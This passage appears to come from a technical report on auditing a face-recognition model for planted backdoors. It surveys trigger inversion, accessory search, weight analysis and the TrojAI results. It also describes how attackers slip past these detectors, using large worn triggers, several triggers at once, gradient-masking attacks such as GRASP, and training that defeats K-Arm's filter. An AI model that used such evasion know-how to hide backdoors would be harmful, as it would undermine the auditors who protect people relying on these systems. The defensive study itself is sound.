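The errors still went almost entirely to the target label, whatever the researchers had done to the square. A mask that partly resembles the trigger should therefore produce a mixture of right names and "person 12", with few other errors, unlike a clean model that simply recognizes masked faces poorly. If the model mistakes, say, 8 of 50 faces for person 12 when they wear a mask from the company's collection, the auditor can try larger, bolder and higher-contrast versions of that mask. A rise from 8 to 30 is strong evidence that the first eight errors were not due to chance.

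A backdoored model can give the target label even when the picture contains no trigger. Pasquini and Böhme repeated their experiment on a backdoored age-estimation model whose original version chose the right age group only about 55% of the time. With the trigger completely covered, the backdoored version still put at least 40% of the faces in the target group, because retraining had redirected most of its ordinary mistakes there. The company can check for the same effect in results it already has. Its model made 20 mistakes on the 2,000 bare-faced photographs. If those mistakes fell on names at random, the probability that any name would receive four or more is about 0.4%, so four different employees mistaken for person 12 would justify a closer look before the masked tests begin.

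These results come from two models that the same research group backdoored by the same method, with a trigger in a fixed position. Pasquini and Böhme note that an attacker might make the trigger more tolerant by varying it during training. A mask photographed on many people would vary without any effort by the attacker, so a worn trigger may well tolerate more variation than the square did. The leak may also be absent from a model that makes hardly any mistakes.

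### Searching a collection of accessories

Trying hundreds of candidate objects in every position and size takes a lot of computing. Raj and colleagues developed a faster way to find which accessory triggers a backdoor and tested it on their 50 backdoored models.

Their method first computes a rough pattern $v$ that pushes many faces towards a suspected target label $t$ when added to the photographs:

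$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(x+v),\, t) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2 \lVert v \rVert_1\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ ranges over 200 clean photographs, and $\ell$ is the usual loss. $\mathrm{TV}(v)$ grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages patterns with many edges, while $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute changes, keeps the pattern from spreading across the whole picture. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. The resulting pattern is usually a coloured smudge that does not correspond to anything a person could wear.

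The second step uses the smudge to guide a test of real objects. A program slides a picture of each accessory over the smudge at several sizes and finds where the two differ least. It then pastes the accessory onto clean photographs at that place and ranks the accessories by the share of faces the model assigns to the target label. Brute force, the comparison method, tries each object at many places and sizes without using the smudge.

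Raj and colleagues gave the search pictures of 50 accessories from the internet that were similar but not identical to the attacker's objects. If the trigger was a pair of red sunglasses, for example, the collection held a different model of red sunglasses. The guided search ranked an accessory of the right kind and colour in its top five for 74% of the backdoored models, compared with 56% for brute force. When the researchers added 101 pictures of unrelated objects, the figures fell to 68% and 38%, so the guided search's advantage grew with the collection.

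Identifying the attacker's trigger is harder than finding an accessory that activates the backdoor. Brute force found an accessory that fooled the model on more than 80% of photographs in 82% of cases, and the guided search did so in 92%. Often the accessory was a different object from the attacker's that also activated the backdoor. A company that only wants to know whether a model is safe to install could have exposed most of these backdoors by pasting many accessories onto its test photographs. The gap between the two methods was much wider for ten models with two-object triggers, where the guided search found a pair that worked more than 80% of the time in eight models and brute force did so in one.

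All of this assumes the auditor already knows the target label. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Raj and colleagues ran the search for every label and flagged the model if any accessory made it misclassify more than 80% of photographs. In tests on ten backdoored and ten clean models, they flagged an average of 94% of the backdoored models and half of the clean ones across repeated runs.

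Half is a very high false alarm rate, and it qualifies the worked example above. Raj and colleagues interpret the alarms as backdoors that the honest models acquired by accident. If they are right, a network that nobody tampered with can identify most wearers of some hat or mask as the same person. The search is especially likely to find such cases because it tries every accessory against each of 1,283 names and puts it where it is most likely to work. A photo session with ten masks in their natural position should turn up far fewer. Even so, 48 errors on person 12 are a reason not to use the model at the door and to repeat the test on comparable models before accusing the contractor.

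The figures may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers used digital objects for both the attack and the search, and they tested on DeepID, a small network from 2014. Their collection contained the same five kinds of accessory as the attacker's, which a real auditor couldn't count on. If the attacker's object resembles nothing in the collection, the second step can't retrieve a good match, and the auditor has only the smudge from the first step.

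## Searching for an unknown trigger by optimisation

Photographs of people in masks, hats and glasses can expose a backdoor only if one of those objects resembles the trigger. Trigger inversion doesn't need such objects. For each name the model can give, a program searches for a small change to the image that makes the model give that name to almost everyone. If one name needs a much smaller change than the others, it may be the target label of a backdoor.

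Inversion searches for the trigger by adjusting a patch pasted onto the photographs while keeping the model's weights fixed. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each adjustment, as it does for the weights during training.

### The search for one name

Most later methods build on Neural Cleanse or compare themselves with it. In this method, Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger with two sets of numbers. The *patch region* $r$ has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern $p$ has a colour for each. Pasting the patch onto photograph $x$ gives

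$$x'_{ij} = (1 - r_{ij})\,x_{ij} + r_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

Where $r_{ij}$ is 0, the photograph is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. A value of 0.3 mixes 30% of the pattern with 70% of the photograph. Intermediate values let the program grow or shrink the region gradually by following a gradient, although no physical object need look like such a mixture.

For a candidate label $t$, the program then solves

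$$\min_{r,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(x'),\, t)\big] + \lambda \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}$$

The first term is the usual loss, which is small when the model $f$ identifies the patched face as person $t$. The second is the size of the patch region. Without this penalty, the program could paste a whole photograph of person $t$ over every face, which would work on any accurate model. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the region shrinks while the patch still works on more than 99% of the photographs.

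For the company's model, the procedure is:

1. Take clean photographs of everyone except person 1, and find the smallest patch that makes the model call them all "person 1".
2. Record the size of its region.
3. Repeat for the other 99 names.
4. Flag any name whose region is abnormally small.

Suppose the attacker's trigger covers an area $|T|$ and works on everyone. The smallest region for person 12, $\delta_{12}$, can then be no larger than $|T|$, because the trigger itself is one solution. For any other name, the patch has to outweigh the wearer's own face using only features that the model learned honestly, and this should take more area. Neural Cleanse therefore relies on

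$$\delta_{12} \le |T| \ll \min_{k \ne 12} \delta_k$$

The second inequality is an assumption about attackers. Wang and colleagues expect them to choose small triggers to avoid being noticed.

### When a region is abnormally small

To decide what counts as abnormal, Neural Cleanse measures how far each size lies from the median. The *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, is the median of those distances. The outlier score of name $k$ is

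$$\text{score}_k = \frac{|\text{size}_k - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The program flags a name if its score is above 2 and its region is smaller than the median.

For example, a model with ten names might have region sizes of 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it have a median of 4, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 4 = 5.93, and the last name scores 79.5 / 5.93 = 13.4. No other name scores above 1.5. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the last name would score only about 3, because its extreme value would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation.

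Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models, four of which recognised faces. The triggers were digital patterns covering 1% to 7% of the image. The highest score was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every matching clean model.

The threshold becomes harder to interpret as the number of names grows. If region sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of names would fall below the limit by chance. The program flagged a smaller share than this in the clean models, but in a backdoored model of 1,283 people it flagged 23 names besides the target. A score of 2.1 for one employee is therefore a reason to repeat the search, and a score of 13 is a reason to look for the cause.

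An attacker can also distort the comparison by planting many backdoors. In a model for 43 traffic signs, the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight signs had their own triggers. The searches still found small regions for all of those signs, so the company should read the whole list of region sizes as well as the flags.

The recovered patch need not look like the attacker's trigger. One face model had a square trigger of 3,481 pixels, but the search found a patch with a size of 311, in a different part of the image, that worked equally well. A large trigger can be easier to find than its size suggests, because the model may react to a fragment of it.

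### Why the search misses worn triggers

Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their models, whose triggers were real objects. They averaged their results over ten target labels, so 10% probably represents one model.

| Trigger | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% |
| White tape | 30% |
| Sunglasses | 10% |
| Bandana | 0% |
| Outlined tattoo | 0% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 0% |

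The scores for the bandana, sunglasses and tattoos often fell well below 2 because the target label's region was not much smaller than those of the other names. In the ten-name example, if a face-sized trigger gives the last name a region of 96 instead of 20, the median stays at 99.5, the MAD becomes 3.5, and the score drops to 3.5 / 5.19 = 0.67. The backdoor may still work every time, even with a region of ordinary size.

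The obvious explanation for the bandana result is the trigger's size. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on small images of traffic signs, the region found for the target no longer stood out once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. On the model of 1,283 people, however, they detected triggers covering up to 39%. They argue that a model with more names usually needs a larger patch before it outputs an untampered name, so a larger trigger can still stand out. The company's model has 100 names and Wenger and colleagues' models had only ten, so Wenger's result may understate how well the search would work on the company's model.

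Other tests suggest a much lower limit. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which presents a rival method, tested Neural Cleanse on a model that classifies ten kinds of object. Neural Cleanse caught every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones.

Neural Cleanse missed the tattoos every time, although they were about as small as the earrings, so size doesn't explain the failure. The method also assumes that one pattern at fixed pixel positions reproduces the trigger. This is true of a digital square in the corner, but a tattoo moves and turns with the head, so a patch at fixed pixels may land on the cheek in one photograph and on the hair in the next. If the patch then fails on more than 1% of the photographs, the search has to enlarge it, and $\delta_t \le |T|$ no longer holds. Wenger and colleagues instead attribute the failure to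 the overlap in neuron activity between faces with and without the trigger, and their experiment does not show which cause mattered more.

The auditor can partly solve the position problem by searching on the cropped and aligned faces that the door system produces. A mask then covers roughly the same pixels in every picture. The mask is still large, though, and its folds and shadows still vary.

If the patch region is fixed in the shape of a face mask and the program chooses only the pattern, a successful search would probably prove little. Zolfi and colleagues printed an optimised pattern on a mask of that shape, and it caused errors in models with no hidden trigger. A mask covers so much of the face that the program could probably find patterns that make a clean model output many different names.

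A single search can miss even a small trigger. Liu and colleagues trained a model to call any image with a yellow rectangle an aeroplane. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse recovered something like the rectangle 60% of the time and something like an aeroplane's wing the other 40%. Detection also depends on the number of clean images. For triggers covering 6% of the image, it fell from around 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class. The company should therefore use most of its 20 photographs of each employee and repeat each search from several starting points.

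### Starting from suspicious units

ABS first looks for the backdoor inside the network, then constructs a patch. In the invented example of person 57, a unit $h$ that detected the patterned mask added $15h$ to the score for "12". An auditor who sets $h$ to 1 by hand, with no mask in the picture, raises that score from 0 to 15 and changes the answer to "person 12".

The auditor doesn't know which unit to change, so ABS tests every unit. It runs clean photographs through the model up to a given layer, sets one unit at a time to a range of values, and records the effect on every name's score. A unit is suspicious if raising its value strongly favours the same name whatever the photograph shows.

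An honest unit can have this effect too, if it represents a distinctive feature of one person. ABS therefore tries to build a patch for each of the ten most suspicious units. The main part of its objective is

$$\min_{r,\,p}\ -w_1\, h_n(x') + w_2\, D(x', x) + w_3 \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}$$

where $h_n$ is the activation of the suspicious unit, $D$ measures how much the other units in its layer change, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are fixed weights. In a well-trained honest network, many units respond to the same parts of the image, so a patch can rarely raise one of them alone. A unit devoted to a trigger is easier to isolate. The last step pastes the patch onto photographs that the search did not use and counts how many receive the suspected name.

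Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, with one clean image per label, and reported detection rates above 90% in most cases. For two backdoored models that recognised 2,622 people, the recovered patches worked on 100% of images, while the best patch for the clean version worked on 10%. This gap is far easier to judge than a difference in region size.

The search also found strong patches for some clean models. On two network designs that classify ten kinds of object, the best patch for a clean model worked on 80% of images. Several of these patches resembled antlers and made the model classify images as deer. In a face model, the equivalent might be one employee's distinctive glasses.

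For a trigger that a person wears, the main weakness of ABS is that it assumes a single unit can carry the backdoor, which may not hold for real objects. Wenger and colleagues could not test ABS on their bandana models because the released program worked only on one dataset of small images of objects. Most of the triggers in ABS's own tests covered about 6% of the image. The search also penalises any patch above a set maximum size, and the auditor would have to raise that limit for a face mask.

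The initial ranking can also go wrong. In one model from the TrojAI programme, the unit that carried the backdoor ranked 134th, so a search limited to the top ten never reached it. Shen, Liu and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on ABS, report this case in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021). They also report that ABS averaged 69% accuracy over the programme's first four rounds.

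### The cost of many names

Neural Cleanse needs one search per target identity if the backdoor works for anyone who wears the trigger. For a one-to-one backdoor, which works for only one wearer and one target, it needs a separate search for each possible pair, using only photographs of that wearer, so the number of searches grows with the square of the number of people.

Wang and colleagues measured a search time of 14.6 seconds per name on a small network that recognises 1,283 people. For a 16-layer network with 2,622 names, they report a total of up to 17 days, or about 560 seconds per name. The table applies these two speeds to other cases, on the assumption that searching for a pair takes as long as searching for a name.

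| People and network | A backdoor for every wearer | A backdoor for one wearer |
|---|---|---|
| 100, small | 24 minutes | 40 hours |
| 100, large | 16 hours | 64 days |
| 1,283, small | 5.2 hours | 278 days |
| 1,283, large | 8 days | 29 years |

These times are for a single graphics processor of the period. Newer processors are faster, and the searches can run side by side, so the company could search all pairs of its 100 employees. An organisation with thousands of enrolled people could not sensibly search every pair.

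Stopping the search early for most names saves much of the time. On the model of 1,283 people, the ranking of names by region size settled after about ten iterations. Wang and colleagues then completed the search only for the 100 most promising names, plus 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread. They still found the target, in 1.3 hours instead of 5.2.

A name that looks unpromising at first may nevertheless be the right one. Shen and colleagues describe a TrojAI model with 14 classes in which the target's region was still larger than most others after ten steps, so a shortlist of five left it out. Their method, K-Arm, never discards a name for good on the basis of its early results. It gives every candidate two rounds of optimisation and then chooses one candidate per round. In 70% of rounds it takes the name with the highest value of

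$$A_k = \frac{\text{first size}_k - \text{current size}_k}{\text{time spent}_k} + \frac{10^5}{\text{current size}_k}$$

and in the other 30% it picks at random. The first term rewards names whose regions are shrinking quickly, which matters most early on. The second rewards small regions and takes over later. A region of 2,000 pixels contributes only 50 to it, and one of 250 contributes 400.

K-Arm can also use the scores on clean photographs to remove names before the search. Through training on the poisoned images, the model came to associate person 12 with the mask and, slightly, with the eyes and hair of everyone who wore it. "Person 12" may therefore rank unusually high on other people's bare faces, even though it seldom comes first. K-Arm keeps the names that rank in the top quarter on at least 65% of the photographs. In models with 1,000 classes, this left about 20 candidates.

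On seven backdoored and seven clean models of that size, K-Arm with this filter classified all 14 correctly in an average of 224 seconds. Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per model and got 71% right. When the backdoors were limited to one source class, Neural Cleanse took about two weeks per model, while K-Arm took about an hour and again made no mistakes.

An attacker who knows about the filter can train the model to keep the target's score low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten small models. Detection fell from 100% to 70%, but the models' accuracy also fell, from 80% to 71.4%, which a buyer would probably notice.

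K-Arm speeds up the search but does not make it suitable for face masks. It flags a model as backdoored if the smallest region falls below a fixed limit, which was 350 pixels for the 1,000-class models, or 0.7% of a 224 by 224 image. The search could therefore expose a face mask only if the model also reacted to a tiny fragment of the mask. Shen and colleagues exclude large triggers from their method's scope.

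### Telling a trigger from a resemblance

Some small patches exist because two people look alike. If persons 31 and 44 differ mainly in their eyebrows, a patch that imitates 44's eyebrows may make any model identify 31 as 44. K-Arm checks for this by searching for patches in both directions. The patches from 31 to 44 and from 44 to 31 should both be small if the two people look alike, whereas the reverse patch is usually much larger if someone planted a backdoor from 31 to 44. Adding this check raised Shen and colleagues' average accuracy from 78% to 89% in three TrojAI rounds.

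Ex-Ray, another method from the TrojAI programme, makes a similar comparison inside the network. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the program first finds the smallest set of units for which swapping values between photographs of two people makes the model swap their names. These units represent the natural difference between the two people. The program then finds the units through which the suspicious patch acts. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch is probably imitating the other person's face. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and ABS by 17% to 41%.

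Both checks help with a patch that contains facial features. But a natural backdoor that links masks to person 12 would still look planted, because a mask isn't part of that person's face.

### Restricting the search to plausible triggers

An unrestricted search often returns scattered pixels that no object could produce. The search can instead reward patterns that look more like objects. TopoTrigger, from a TrojAI team led by SRI International, favours patches with few disconnected pieces. It runs several times and penalises shapes and colours that repeat earlier results. A second network then evaluates the candidates by their shape, colour and effect. According to Reese and colleagues, that network's accuracy rises by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of example models. To train such a network, the company would need a large collection of face models with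 known backdoors.

The accessory search of Raj and colleagues goes further by returning only real objects. When they produced its starting smudge with only a penalty on size, much as in Neural Cleanse, an accessory of the right kind and colour appeared in the top five for 66% of models. Adding a penalty on edges raised this to 74%. For triggers made of two objects, it raised the share of models in which the search found a working pair from 50% to 80%. The edge penalty favours broad patches of colour, which seems to suit worn objects better than favouring small regions alone.

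The method is weaker as a test for whether a model has a backdoor at all. It raises many false alarms on clean models, and Raj and colleagues report an *AUC* of 0.817. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the method did flag a backdoored model, it identified the right person as the target label 90% of the time.

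Other methods give up the assumption of a fixed pixel pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier searches miss triggers such as a change of photographic style, which alters every image differently. What stays constant may be the network's internal response. Their method, FeatureRE, rests on the observation that the late-layer activations $a$ of triggered images lie close to a *hyperplane*, which means that they satisfy an equation of the form

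$$u \cdot a = c$$

with the same $u$ and $c$ for every image. The faces may differ in every other respect, but this one weighted sum hardly changes. FeatureRE searches for an alteration of the input that produces such a constant response and also leads to the target label. Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93% across several collections of images and kinds of attack.

UNICORN searches for a region, a pattern and a transformation of the image at the same time. The transformation might, for example, express the image as a sum of waves, so that a trigger spread over all the pixels becomes a small change to a few frequencies. The triggers it recovered worked on 95.6% of images on average.

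In principle, this approach fits a face mask well. The mask covers thousands of pixels that change with every fold and shadow, but a network that reliably identifies the wearer as "person 12" must respond to all those versions in some common way. FeatureRE and UNICORN are therefore promising additions to an audit, but the reported tests used digital triggers on general image collections, so their performance on worn objects is uncertain.

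### Results in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme tested inversion on many models that the competing teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues list the following AUC values for its image classification rounds.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
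| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The best methods thus ranked a backdoored model above a clean one about nine times out of ten, while Indiana's method did only somewhat better than guessing in some rounds. "Trigger inversion" covers methods of very different quality, so the company should ask which one an auditor used. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

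The images in the first four rounds showed shapes like traffic signs in front of street scenes, and the triggers were coloured polygons or Instagram filters. The filters change the whole picture, so the programme tested more than small patches. But neither kind of trigger folds, turns or casts shadows the way a mask does on a moving face. An AUC of 0.9 in these rounds is therefore little evidence of how well a detector would do on the bandana models that Neural Cleanse missed.

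Reese and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. Inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small "in the feature space", meaning that it has little effect on the network's internal activations. It can also work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. Wang and colleagues had already seen the problem with several triggers when they tested nine white squares in different places, all leading to one traffic sign label. Each run of Neural Cleanse found only one of the squares.

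An attacker can also make a backdoor harder for these searches to find. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that changes how quickly the model's output varies around images with the trigger, so that searches guided by gradients miss the backdoor even though the trigger still works.

### Recent work on large triggers

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that larger models and sharper images still make inversion harder, and that triggers filling the whole image are significantly harder to detect than smaller ones. It also addresses attacks that hide the trigger among features already present in the image, where an imprecise search tends to recover those features and miss the trigger. The paper argues that researchers long focused more on identifying the target label than on reconstructing the trigger accurately, and that better reconstruction also improves detection.

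For the company, an accurate reconstruction would have another use. A recovered patch that resembled stripes or lettering across the mouth would suggest which masks to print and photograph next. (It could also help in repairing the model.)

DeBackdoor, a method that Childress and colleagues review, searches for a trigger by running the model on candidate images, without using its weights or gradients. It tries to improve a smoothed measure of how well the trigger works, because a plain success rate on ten photographs changes only in steps of 10%, which hides small improvements. Childress and colleagues report near-perfect detection across several network designs, datasets and attacks, using few clean images. They also caution that trigger inversion in general has significant difficulty with triggers made of several parts, such as a mask that works only together with a hat.

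None of these results shows that any of the searches would reliably find the patterned mask. A sensible plan is to run a fast method such as K-Arm for small triggers, then an accessory search and a feature-space method for larger ones. The company could then photograph real people wearing whatever objects the searches suggest. If the searches find nothing, the company has good evidence against a small fixed patch that works for everyone, but much weaker evidence against a mask.

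### Searching without names

A model that outputs embeddings has no label $t$ to put into the formula. The simplest substitute is the company's own list of enrolled employees. For employee $k$ with stored embedding $e_k$, the program can look for a small patch that brings everyone's embedding close to $e_k$:

$$\min_{r,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \cos(f(x'),\, e_k)\big] + \lambda \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}$$

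This yields 100 region sizes, which the auditor can compare using the same outlier score as before. The search is suited to finding a backdoor that makes a masked face match an employee's ordinary record. It could miss the kind built by Le Roux and colleagues, which makes people wearing the trigger match one another. Their embeddings gather in a region that may contain no enrolled bare-faced employee, in which case none of the 100 searches would target it.

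To find that kind, the program can drop the target and look for a patch that makes different people similar to each other:

$$\max_{r,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_{i \ne j}\big[\cos(f(x'_i),\, f(x'_j))\big] - \lambda \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ number the people in the first sum and are pixel positions, as before, in the second. The penalty is essential because a patch that covered the whole face would turn all the photographs into the same picture and give a perfect similarity of 1 in any model.

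This search takes the same time however many people the company enrols, but it returns only one region size, with no sizes for other names to compare it with. A working patch is not suspicious in itself. Chen, Shen and colleagues used nearly the same objective to design their FIBA patches, which made different people match in six untampered models.

The auditor therefore has to establish the normal size by running the same search on several independently obtained embedding models. If the search finds regions of 2,000 to 3,000 pixels for those models but only 300 for the contractor's, the difference needs explaining. If it also finds 2,500 for the contractor's model, there is no sign of a small trigger, but one the size of a face mask could still be there. All the models must receive faces cropped and aligned to the same size. The auditor should also set each threshold to the same false match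 rate, because otherwise a difference in region size may only reflect how strictly each system decides that two faces match.

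## Looking for signs in the weights and in comparisons with other models

Every search for a trigger assumes something about its size or shape, and a patterned face mask doesn't fit most of those assumptions. The auditor can instead look for side effects of the backdoor. Training on poisoned images gives the model different weights than clean training would have, and makes its output differ from other models' output on a face that carries the trigger.

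### Learning what backdoored weights look like

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in the parameters without running the model on any image. Nobody knows in advance which weights a backdoor will change, so most methods learn from examples. Reese and colleagues describe one that a team from ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley, used in the TrojAI programme:

1. Collect many models for the same task, some clean and some backdoored.
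2. For each layer of each model, compute summary numbers such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the standard deviation and the largest singular values (which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions).
3. Train a second classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

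Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a unit that detects the patterned mask needs five of them to be 0.2. The standard deviation would rise to 0.024 and the largest weight would roughly triple, so the layer would look odd beside the same layer in clean models. In a layer of a million weights, the same five weights would raise the standard deviation only to 0.020005. The largest weight would still look odd, but training could instead make the unit detect the mask through thousands of tiny changes, none of them unusual.

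The ICSI method did well on some tasks and poorly on others. Its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five rounds on malware detection, language and reinforcement learning, but 0.72 in a later malware round. It was 0.75 in the only round in this set that involved images, where the models had to locate objects in a picture. The method is fast, though. The team processed every model in under an hour in all but the object detection round, while a single trigger search on a large face network can take days.

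### One weight at a time

Another TrojAI method skips the summary numbers and treats every single weight as possible evidence. It writes each model's weights as one long list, subtracts the weights of a reference model of the same design, and rescales each block of weights. It then measures how well each weight $k$ separates the clean examples from the backdoored ones on its own:

$$\sigma_k = |\text{AUC}_k - 0.5|$$

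A weight with an AUC of 0.5 carries no information. One with an AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, since it is just reliably lower in backdoored models instead of higher. The method keeps the 25 most informative blocks and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. For a suspect whose selected weights are $x$, it computes

$$P(\text{backdoored}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u \cdot x + b)}}$$

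where $u$ and $b$ come from training on the examples.

In the September 2022 round for image classifiers, with 288 example models of three designs, this simple formula reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the best competing method. For object detection, with 121 example models, every version of the formula scored between 0.51 and 0.56, close to guessing, while another method reached 0.93.

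The formula works only if the weight at a given place in the list has the same function in every model. This isn't guaranteed, because the numbering of a network's units is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights into and out of them, changes the list of weights but not the model's outputs. Models that start from the same pretrained network mostly keep its numbering. Models that start from random weights have no shared numbering, so the researchers sorted the weights of those models by size within each block, which discards their positions.

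| Example models | AUC, original order | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, random start | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Ten kinds of object, random start | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, random start | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| September 2022 round, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| September 2022 round, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the detector work on models trained from random weights, but made it less accurate in the TrojAI round, where models typically started from pretrained networks. An auditor therefore needs to know which starting point the contractor used before deciding whether to sort.

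### Why the examples have to match

To use either method, the company would need a collection of face models with known backdoors, and it would probably have to train them itself. They should have the same network design as the contractor's model. The spread of a layer's weights also depends on the training data, the learning rate and the length of training. If the examples differ from the suspect in these respects, the second classifier may react to the contractor's training settings and not to a backdoor. (Such detectors can also overfit their example models.)

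The collection doesn't always have to be large. On two small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the version with sorted weights reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 example models. It also worked when the example models had a checkerboard trigger and the suspect models had a watermark, or the reverse. This is encouraging for a company that can't guess the contractor's trigger, but these networks had only three and five layers.

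Reese and colleagues report that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the data and the kind of trigger held fixed. A larger network leaves more room for a backdoor to be spread over many slight changes. It also yields more numbers per model, so the second classifier needs more examples to learn which of them matter. Reese and colleagues treat the trend with caution because it mixes different network designs, and some may show backdoors more clearly than others.

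The changes that a backdoor makes to the weights are also easier to detect when the ordinary task is hard enough to leave the network little spare capacity. When the task is easy, many weights do nothing essential, and their random variation hides these changes. Telling 100 employees apart is easy for a network like ResNet50, so the contractor's model is likely to be one of the harder ones to check this way.

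### Detectors that choose their own evidence

These methods extract numbers chosen by hand, but a detector can also learn which numbers to extract during training. The SRI team in TrojAI built a network that takes another network's raw weights as input and gives the same answer however the units are numbered, because it combines the weights only through operations such as $\sum_i x_i$ and $\sum_i x_i^2$, whose results don't depend on order.

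This network had an AUC of 0.80 on models that detect malicious PDF files, compared with 0.67 for a similar network that received only histograms of the weights. But ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics processor has, so the team tried the raw-weight version only on the PDF round, where the models were small.

Meta Neural Trojan Detection, or MNTD, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, learns from a model's answers instead of its weights. Unnervik and Marcel summarise it as a binary classifier trained on clean and backdoored networks with varied backdoor settings. The detector feeds a fixed set of query images $q_1, \dots, q_k$ to the suspect $f$ and passes all the outputs to a classifier $g$:

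$$\text{score} = g\big(f(q_1), \dots, f(q_k)\big)$$

Training adjusts both $g$ and the pixels of the queries so that the outputs of clean and backdoored example models differ as much as possible. The queries only have to produce outputs that a backdoor tends to shift, so they don't need to contain the trigger or look like faces.

MNTD would suit a company that can only query the contractor's model, because it doesn't need the weights. It still needs the example models, each of which must produce the same kind of output as the contractor's model, in this case 100 scores.

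### Anomaly detection with clean face models only

A company that can't build backdoored examples can still learn how clean models vary and check whether the suspect model falls outside that range. Unnervik and Marcel tried this on FaceNet, a face embedding model, using a public collection of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. They started with a version already trained on the collection and trained its last two layers further, 30 times on clean images and 22 times with poisoned images added. The triggers, pasted onto the photographs digitally, included a flower, an eyebrow, a white square and a checkerboard.

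Their detector examines a single layer, a table of 512 by 1,792 weights:

1. Cut the layer into 1,792 columns of 512 numbers each, and pool the columns from 18 of the clean networks.
2. Compress each column to 76 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the columns vary most. The 76 numbers retain 95% of the variation.
3. Describe where the compressed columns lie with a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clouds that each have a centre $\mu_i$, a spread $\Sigma_i$ and a share $\omega_i$ of the columns.
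4. Compress the suspect's columns $x_j$ in the same way and compute how well they fit the clouds:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{1792} \log \sum_i \omega_i \, \mathcal{N}(x_j \mid \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

A low score means the suspect network has columns where clean networks rarely have any. Of the mixtures Unnervik and Marcel tried, the best fit had exactly 1,792 components, one per column. They infer that clean training puts the weights in much the same places each time, so a displaced column is noticeable.

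The detector scored all 12 held-out clean networks higher than any of the 22 backdoored ones, for an AUC of 1.0. Cutting the layer into 512 rows instead of columns gave the same result.

Twelve clean networks are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the detector had used a threshold chosen in advance and raised no false alarms on them, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, with 95% confidence. An AUC of 1.0 shows only that some threshold separates these particular models. The training of the backdoored networks also gave extra weight to the impostor and the victim, which the clean runs presumably did not do, so the detector may have picked up some of that difference.

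The set-up made detection easier in a more important way. A contractor can train every layer, but these 52 networks all started from the same weights and only their last two layers could change. Any trace of the backdoor therefore had to be in or right next to the layer under examination.

The doctoral thesis *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) repeated the test under less favourable conditions. The networks were trained with a margin loss, as face embedding models usually are, and training could also change the last convolution layer and the temporary classification layer. The test used more clean networks than before, 135 to learn from and 58 for testing, along with 18 backdoored ones.

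| Layer examined | AUC |
|---|---|
| Last convolution layer | 0.78 |
| Embedding layer (AUC of 1.0 in the first study) | 0.55 and 0.57 |
| Temporary classification layer | 0.63 and 0.45 |

Each row gives two figures, one for each way of cutting the layer. The detector now did little better than guessing on the layer that had given perfect scores. Unnervik suspects that a backdoor's effects spread through the network as training changes more layers. The exact figures are uncertain with only 18 backdoored networks, but the fall from 1.0 is far too large to be chance.

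The method also takes a lot of computation, and it needs the clean training images. These may be easier to get for published models, since Unnervik points out that developers often name the public collection they used, and that an auditor can then retrain the model several times. The contractor's model was presumably also trained on photographs of the company's own staff. The company could supply similar photographs, but it would have to guess the training settings.

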